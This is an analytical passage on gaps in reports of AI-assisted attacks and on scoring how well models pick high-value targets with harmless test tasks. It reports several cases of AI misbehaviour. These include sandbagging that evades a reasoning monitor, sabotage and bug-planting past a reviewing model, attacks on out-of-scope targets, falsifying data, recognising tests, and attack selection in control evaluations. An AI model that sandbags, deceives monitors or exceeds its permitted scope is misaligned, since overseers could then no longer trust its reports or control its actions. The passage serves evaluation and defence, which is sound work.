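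Biasini and colleagues at Talos also disagree with Anthropic about skill. In the logs, what AI could do for attackers depended largely on the skill they already had, and novices ended up with crude tools that they couldn't improve. Anthropic maintains that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and in the study of banned accounts, technical skill correlated with the rest of the risk score at only r = 0.28. The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. The risk score measures how worrying a request is, including harm that never happened, while the Talos team looked at what people had managed to build. If the Talos team is right, selective harm should depend for some time on people who already know a field, like the archive's clerk, and AI would make them more dangerous before it did the same for novices.

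### Operations that nobody reports

All this evidence is limited to operations that somebody noticed. The dataset *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) shows this limit unusually clearly. Daniel Miessler, who made it, explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that it covers attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of it. By 17 November 2026 it contained 289 attacks, with the evidence graded as confirmed for 146, strong for 110 and suspected for 33.

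| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The rise is steep, but each entry is one operation, whether it hit one person or thousands of companies, so the totals don't separate bulk harm from selective harm. They also depend on how many people are looking. According to the website, its counts show "what got noticed and written up", which may differ from what happened. MIT similarly warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable in its own collection of AI incidents.

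Coverage is thin even for the attacks that somebody noticed. Only 57 of the 289 have two or more independent publishers, and 201 have just one. Ecologists use the number of species a survey recorded once and the number it recorded twice to estimate how many it missed. Applied here, their usual formula gives 201² / (2 × 57), or about 350 missing attacks, which is more than the dataset contains. The formula assumes that any publisher could have noticed any attack, but only Anthropic can see what people type into Claude, so many attacks would have a single publisher even if none were missing. The estimate is therefore only weak evidence that the record is far from complete.

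Quiet operations are probably much less complete still. Suppose that investigators find each operation of some kind with probability q, independently of the others, and that N such operations take place. The chance that they find none at all is

(1 − q)^N

If they find half of all loud operations and ten take place, the chance of hearing about none is one in a thousand, so an empty record would be excellent evidence that loud operations were rare. If they find only one in a hundred quiet operations, the chance of hearing about none is 90% when ten take place and 37% when a hundred do, so an empty record would hardly distinguish between a hundred quiet operations and none.

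At the same rates, with half of loud operations and one in a hundred quiet ones reported, a collection of 90 loud cases and 10 quiet ones would represent about 180 loud operations and 1,000 quiet ones. Most operations would be quiet, even though nine in ten of the collected cases are loud. Nobody knows the true rates, and these only illustrate how much the estimate depends on them.

Some narrow attacks in the dataset became public because they failed. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 involve a faked voice or image of a company's chief executive, a highly selective kind of fraud, and the dataset labels four of those five as attempts. A company that detects such a fraud can report it with some pride, but a company that paid has reasons to keep quiet, and a company that never discovered the fraud can't report it.

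These records can miss selective harm even when the victim eventually notices it, because they include an attack only if somebody finds evidence that AI was used. If someone forges the title to a piece of land, the owner will notice when a stranger moves in. But that may take years, and by then there may be no sign that a model helped to choose the title. An operation that sent two million messages leaves much more evidence of AI use than one that made a single request.

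The filter doesn't always favour conspicuous operations. A company that runs a model can read what its users ask for, so it can catch a request that names ten citizens, whereas a security firm watching network traffic would see nothing unusual. It can also receive tips. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from people investigating the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, and a campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. A secret police file on a dissident is more notable than another batch of stolen passwords, so narrowly targeted cases could be overrepresented among those Anthropic publishes, even if they are underrepresented among those it finds.

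A company can no longer see what attackers do once they switch to models they run themselves. The Malian platform runs entirely on local models, and banning the consultant's account did not stop it. After one model refused, an attacker in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. A security service with confidential files on its targets has more reason than a spammer to keep everything on its own machines, so selective cases would disappear from the companies' reports faster than bulk ones.

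Reports also lag behind events. In early November 2026, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts had not yet seen attacks on software flaws rise in line with the number of flaws that AI was helping to uncover. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced its marked rise and dated it to September. Although the two statements measure slightly different things, attacks with AI had apparently been increasing for weeks before the agency could report it, even though the attacks were noisy and their victims reported them. Anthropic's September report lags in another way, because the misuse it covers involved none of the company's most capable models, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities.

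Comparing reports over time would be more informative than reading any single one, provided that the cases were found and selected in the same way. Anthropic's August 2025 report consists of cyberattacks and fraud, while its September 2026 report has a whole section on surveillance, with many people singled out by name. Selective misuse may be growing, but the later report also covers weapons, biology and influence operations, and the company now has more investigative methods and automatic detectors for finding such cases. To distinguish growth from better detection, Anthropic would have to publish how many accounts it examined for each kind of misuse and how it found the ones it banned.

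## How to test targeting judgement and read the result

An archive holds 1,000 records, and its staff have listed the ten most important. An AI agent with a stolen password copies five records, four of which are on the list. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five records from 1,000, and only about 208,000 of them include four or more of those ten. An agent choosing at random would do this well about once in 40 million attempts.

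That rules out chance, as long as the staff made the list before the theft. If they made it afterwards, they may have persuaded themselves that the missing records were the important ones.

The result rules out blind choice but little else. Suppose a folder marked "land titles" holds 20 records, including eight of the ten on the list. An intruder who opened that folder and copied five records at random would get at least four of the ten about 6% of the time. A skilled judge with an 80% chance of choosing a listed record on each pick would do so about 74% of the time. The theft is more than two million times as likely under the folder rule as under blind choice. But it is only about 13 times as likely under skilled judgement as under the folder rule. If intruders who follow folder names are 13 times as common as skilled judges, the two explanations are equally likely after the theft.

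The importance of the records may also be public knowledge, or a person may have told the agent what to take, as people did in many of the reported cases.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A simple rule | The agent took unimportant records that fit the rule and ignored important ones that don't |
| Public knowledge | Newspapers or court rulings mention all four records, and the agent left alone those that matter for unpublished reasons |
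| A person chose | Somebody named the records, or searched for them, before the agent had read anything |
| The model's own judgement | The agent read widely first, and picks the same records again from a copy of the archive with the folders shuffled |

Investigators can learn more from replaying the theft on a copy than from the logs, because they can change one thing at a time. If they swap the contents of two folders and the agent still copies from the one marked "land titles", it was following the label. But they need the same model and instructions, which they may not have.

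Even a perfect replay covers only one archive, but measuring how well a model chooses targets requires many. None of them needs to contain anything dangerous.

### Harmless tasks with known answers

Repair, audit and debugging all require picking the few items that matter most. An evaluator could simulate a water network with 1,000 leaking pipes, let the model choose ten to repair, and score the water saved. Or the evaluator could plant overpayments in 1,000 expense claims, let the model choose ten for a full audit, and score the money recovered. In a program with 1,000 known faults, the model could choose ten to fix, and the score could be the number of crashes prevented. A model has no reason to refuse these tasks, and a good result is useful in itself.

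The evaluator has to know the value of every possible choice. Expense claims are the easiest because the overpayments add up. Pipes are harder because mending one may save nothing until the next one is mended too, so the evaluator has to compute the best set of ten as a whole. This is often feasible. According to Malacaria and Zhang, the method behind their computed optimum typically solves attack graphs of 20,000 nodes in under four minutes.

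### The capture score

The capture score puts the value of a model's choices on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1:

(value of the model's choice − value of random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of random choice)

Suppose ten random expense claims contain 1% of the overpaid money on average, and the best ten contain 40%. The ten largest claims contain 15%, and the ten the model picks contain 25%. On a scale where random picks score 0 and the best picks score 1, the model scores (25 − 1) / (40 − 1), or 0.62, and picking the largest claims scores 14/39, or 0.36. Sorting claims by size is therefore enough to get more than half of the model's score. If picking the largest claims scores 0 instead, the model scores 10/25, or 0.40. An evaluator should report both of the model's scores.

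Developers already use scores of this form. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a model five hours to improve a small AI model by further training. The score is 0 if the small model doesn't improve and 1 if it matches an existing, fully trained version of itself. OpenAI raises any negative result to 0, which would be a mistake for a capture score. Half of a blind chooser's results may fall below 0, and raising them to 0 would make the average look like skill. Consistently negative scores are also useful, because a model that does worse than chance is either following a bad rule or avoiding the right answers.

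The top of the scale may also be out of reach. In another OpenAI test, which rewards faster training of a small language model, a score of 1 would mean training it in no time, and the best human solution scores 0.72. Choosing perfectly among expense claims may also be impossible if some overpayments leave no trace in the paperwork. If the best use of the available evidence would find 30% of the money, nobody can expect to score more than 0.74, and a model that scores 0.62 has achieved 83% of what was possible.

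A single test is also misleading when value is highly concentrated. If the overpayments follow a Pareto distribution in which the top ten claims account for 40% of the money, the largest alone accounts for about 25%. A model that found that claim and picked the other nine at random would score about 0.63, slightly better than the model in the example, while one that found the other nine but missed the largest would score about 0.36, no better than sorting by size. The evaluator should therefore also report how many of the top ten claims the model found and average over many sets of claims.

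The number of tests needed depends on how much the scores vary. If results from single tests have a standard deviation of 0.3, a hundred tests give an average with a 95% margin of about 0.06 either way, which is enough to distinguish 0.62 from 0.36. Reliably telling apart two models whose true scores differ by 0.05 would take more than 500 tests of each. Each test has to use a different set of claims, since running one set a hundred times shows only how consistent the model is on that set.

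### Paying for information

The capture score does not count what the model spent on gathering information, but a second score can subtract that cost. Suppose the model may check the receipts behind any claim before it chooses, and each check costs 0.1% of all the overpaid money. One model checks 60 claims and captures 25% of the overpaid money, so it nets 19%. Another checks ten and captures 22%, so it nets 21%. The first has the higher capture score (0.62 against 0.54), but the second used its budget better.

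To put net value on the same scale, the evaluator needs to know the highest expected net value of any strategy. The evaluator can calculate this because they set the odds when generating the claims. If the best strategy nets 28% and choosing without looking nets 1%, the two models score 18/27 and 20/27, or 0.67 and 0.74.

Arxidin and colleagues scored designs by dividing information by cost, which is sensible for comparing experiments but can mislead here. If one look costs 1 and recovers 3, and another costs 10 and recovers 20, dividing ranks the first higher, even though it leaves only 2 after costs and the second leaves 10. Subtracting the cost from the amount recovered ranks them correctly when the model has the budget for either.

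The evaluator should also vary the price of looking at a claim. A model with good judgement would look at most of the claims at a hundredth of the original price and hardly any at ten times the original price. If a model looks at 60 claims whatever the price, it is doing so out of habit, and its good score at one price was luck.

### Controls

Labels can give the answer away, even in a carefully built test. OpenAI asked models which of five similar proteins would bind to a target. The standard prediction software rated all five highly, so picking the protein it rated highest wouldn't work. Exactly one was right each time. The instructions left this out, but some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from an identifier in the test's settings that contained "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI decided to retire the test. An evaluator can look for such leaks by replacing names with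 neutral codes and running a version with blank receipts. Any score reliably above 0 on the blank version comes from somewhere other than the evidence.

A model can also appear to show judgement when it is recalling something from its training data. In one public security benchmark, GPT-6 Astra failed with the software flaw it had been given but succeeded by recalling a different known one. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. A targeting test can avoid the problem more easily by generating new items each time.

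The evaluator should run every task in several wordings. When Malacaria and Zhang reworded their instructions to omit any mention of reducing risk, the average rating of the strongest-first plans rose from 3.55 to 3.92, mainly because of one of the four raters. If rewording changes a capture score by more than the gap between two models, that gap means little.

Simple-rule baselines should include every shortcut an attacker could use without reading the items, such as picking the largest, newest or best-connected ones, or those marked urgent. Testers should report the best-scoring baseline.

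Human baselines need people who take the task seriously and have the same material and budget as the model. Testing both outsiders and people who know the field helps, because a model that only matches outsiders adds little to what an attacker could already do. OpenAI sets several of its biology thresholds at the 80th percentile of a group of experts, with groups of 12 to 36 people. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile depends mostly on the third- and fourth-best participants, so it can vary a lot between groups.

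Tests should also vary how concentrated the value is. When every item is worth the same, perfect and random choice capture equal value, so the capture score is undefined (0/0). When the top ten claims hold 5% of the money, perfect choice captures only four percentage points more than random choice, so capturing one more point raises the score by 0.25. When they hold 40%, one more point raises it by less than 0.03. Getting a reliable score therefore takes many more tests when value is spread more evenly. Those tests are still worth running because some models may find one enormous item easily but be unable to rank ordinary ones.

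Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is the hardest thing to control for. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate errors by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that if GPT-6 Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because the model was following instructions, this is evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted.

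Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from its latest dangerous capability evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1, a less restricted configuration of Fable 5.1, and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's experiment casts doubt on checks that rely on reading transcripts.

Further training may reveal ability that the first test missed. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), researchers trained a model to hide its abilities, and it fell to 36.1% of its normal performance on a dangerous capability evaluation. Safety training against hiding brought it back to 95.6%. An evaluator could train a model briefly on solved sets of claims. If its score jumped from 0.1 to 0.6 after a few examples, that would suggest the model already had the ability and had either hidden it or misunderstood the task. Either way, the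 evaluator should use the higher score to judge danger.

Honest refusals cause a similar problem if the evaluator describes the task in a threatening way. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on its answers alone and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct to get an upper limit. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 targeting tests and averages 0.62 on the rest. Its score is 0.50 if refusals count as 0, 0.62 if they are left out, and 0.70 if they count as 1. Using harmless tasks mostly avoids the problem. An evaluator could measure the effect of the description directly by presenting the same numbers once as leaking pipes and once as bank accounts, because only the story changes.

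### Ranking, looking, acting and willingness

A test that combines several abilities can't show which of them a model lacks, so each needs its own measurement.

| Measurement | What the model gets | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | All the evidence on every claim | Capture score of its ten choices |
| Seeking information | A bare list and a price for each look | Net value after costs |
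| Acting | The ten right claims | Share of them it corrects properly |
| Willingness | An ordinary task with an opening for harm | How often it takes the opening |

In a game from Anthropic's 2024 study, one model tried to slip bugs past another that reviewed its code. The attacker won only if several bugs with real consequences stayed in place for a simulated two weeks without arousing suspicion. Requiring consequences was a good idea because it stopped trivial bugs from counting. But the game did not separate targeting judgement from other factors, since the attacker could lose by putting bugs in the wrong places, writing clumsy code or facing a skilled reviewer. It won about 10% of games against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result depended heavily on the reviewer.

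A model's willingness to attack a target can change while its ability stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises where attacking outside targets was beyond the permitted scope. The model attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be a simulation, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for real work.

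### Rare occasions

Suppose a model completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and does nothing harmful. If it did harm in one task in 1,000, it would complete all 3,000 harmlessly only 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harm is at most about 1 in 1,000. In general, if a model does no harm in n tasks, the upper bound is about 3/n.

That bound is weaker than it sounds for selective harm. If the occasion for serious harm arises once in 10,000 tasks, the chance that 3,000 tasks never include it is

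(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰

or 74%. A model that took every such occasion would then usually pass with a perfect record. Over ten million tasks in real use, it would do serious harm about 1,000 times, and this is consistent with the bound of 1 in 1,000, which allows up to 10,000 harmful acts.

Larger tests are more likely to catch selective harm, but they can still miss it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment. A monitor flagged 34 for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and none as part of a broader harmful plan. In a test that size, an opportunity for selective harm that arises once in 10,000 tasks would appear about five times. A model that acted on one in five such opportunities would still have a 34% chance of acting on none of them. These opportunities may also be rarer in one company's coding tasks than in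 customers' work.

Small tests can miss even behaviour that isn't especially rare. In an exercise set up by the evaluation group Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. When the instructions explained what harm false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate, it would have falsified data in about 34 of them, so the explanation clearly made a difference.

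An evaluator can instead create the occasions on purpose. If an occasion arises once in 10,000 tasks, getting 30 by chance would take about 300,000 random tasks. If a model faces 30 created occasions and never does harm, it probably does harm on fewer than one occasion in ten. The evaluator can then multiply this rate by how often the occasion arises in real use. If that is once in 10,000 tasks and the model does harm on at most one occasion in ten, the overall rate is at most 1 in 100,000 tasks.

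Models may recognise staged occasions as tests. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Random tasks are more realistic but rarely give the model an opportunity for selective harm, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test and to be suspicious if their results disagree.

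*Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety* finds that safety estimates may be too optimistic when tests don't account for a model's choice of when to act.

### What a high score means for volume limits

A model with a higher capture score does more harm with each action that a limit allows. A model that picks ten of 1,000 items at random does 1% of the possible harm on average, however concentrated the harm is. The next table shows the harm that a model with a capture score of 0.62 would do with ten choices.

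| Share of harm in the top ten items | Harm from the model's ten choices | Blind choices needed for the same harm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 250 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 65 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 35 |
| 1% (all equal) | 1% | 10 |

In the first row, someone who set a limit of ten with careless intruders in mind has allowed as much harm as they would have expected from 250 actions. Lowering the limit won't fix this, because the largest item alone accounts for about a quarter of the harm, so that item needs its own check. In the third row, cutting the limit from ten to three would fix much of the problem, and in the last row there is no reason to change anything. An organisation therefore needs to know how concentrated the harm is among its own items, as well as the model's score. It should use the best score among all the models an intruder could get, since the limit on its system applies to anyone using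 it, whatever help they have.

For known biological threats, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis, but if it is right, counting requests and banning users who keep asking works well. Testing how well models pick out the decisive problem in harmless laboratory work would be one way to check how much repeated help an attacker needs.

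A high score doesn't show that a model can break into anything. The model starts the expense-claim test with all the claims, but an intruder would have to get access to them first. A high score also doesn't show intent to cause harm, since the model did what an honest auditor would do. Judgement about expense claims may not carry over to other fields. Similar scores on pipes, claims and software faults would make it more likely that judgement carries over, while widely varying scores would suggest that the model's performance depends on knowledge of particular fields.

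### Is it only general ability?

A capture score might only repeat what other benchmarks already show, because models that do well at most things will probably do well at this too. To find out, researchers would have to test many models on both the capture test and a general benchmark, and allow for noise when comparing the scores. If repeated measurements show a reliability of 0.8 for the capture score and 0.9 for the general benchmark, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed about 0.85 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.9), even if they measure the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.8 would then mean that the two are almost indistinguishable.

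With 30 models, though, the 95% interval around 0.8 runs from about 0.62 to 0.90, which is consistent with either conclusion. Models from the same developer also resemble one another, so the 30 provide less evidence than 30 independent models would. A better test is to compare models of about the same general ability and see whether those with higher capture scores achieve more per action on a new kind of task. If they don't, the objection is right.

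The available evidence only partly supports the objection. In the robot kitchens, the model with slightly better physical skills completed far fewer full tasks, and in the simulated shop a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family. OpenAI tested ranking directly by asking models to predict how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell would package their contents, then scoring how closely the predicted order matched the real one. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, although Astra broke into ten of 22 targets in an internal security test and Sol broke into only one. The ranking task requires specialised biology, so its results may be a poor guide to other kinds of ranking.

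Even if the objection is right, the archive could use the capture score, along with its own figures on concentration, to determine whether its limit should be ten edits or three, which it couldn't do with a coding benchmark.

### What developers report

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra includes capability tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, but none reports a score for targeting judgement. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from the same month, has no section on it either. The closest tests in that card require a model to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without making a monitor suspicious. On a set of realistic computer-administration tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13% with it. The instructions specify the side task, so the model doesn't have to work out what would do the most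 harm.

The companies' safety frameworks don't list targeting judgement among the main abilities they track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with sandbagging and bypassing safety mechanisms among the topics still under research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) has capability levels for several kinds of misuse, for AI research, and for stealth and situational awareness. A model could rank targets very well without crossing a threshold in either framework.

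Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have their own cards, and a developer could add a capture score to the next one fairly easily. OpenAI already has a collection of 41 real bugs from its own research, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of them. That test measures whether a model can fix each bug, but not whether it can identify which bugs matter most. If OpenAI has records of how much work each bug delayed, it could show a model all 41, let it fix only four, and score it by how much of the researchers' time those fixes would have saved.
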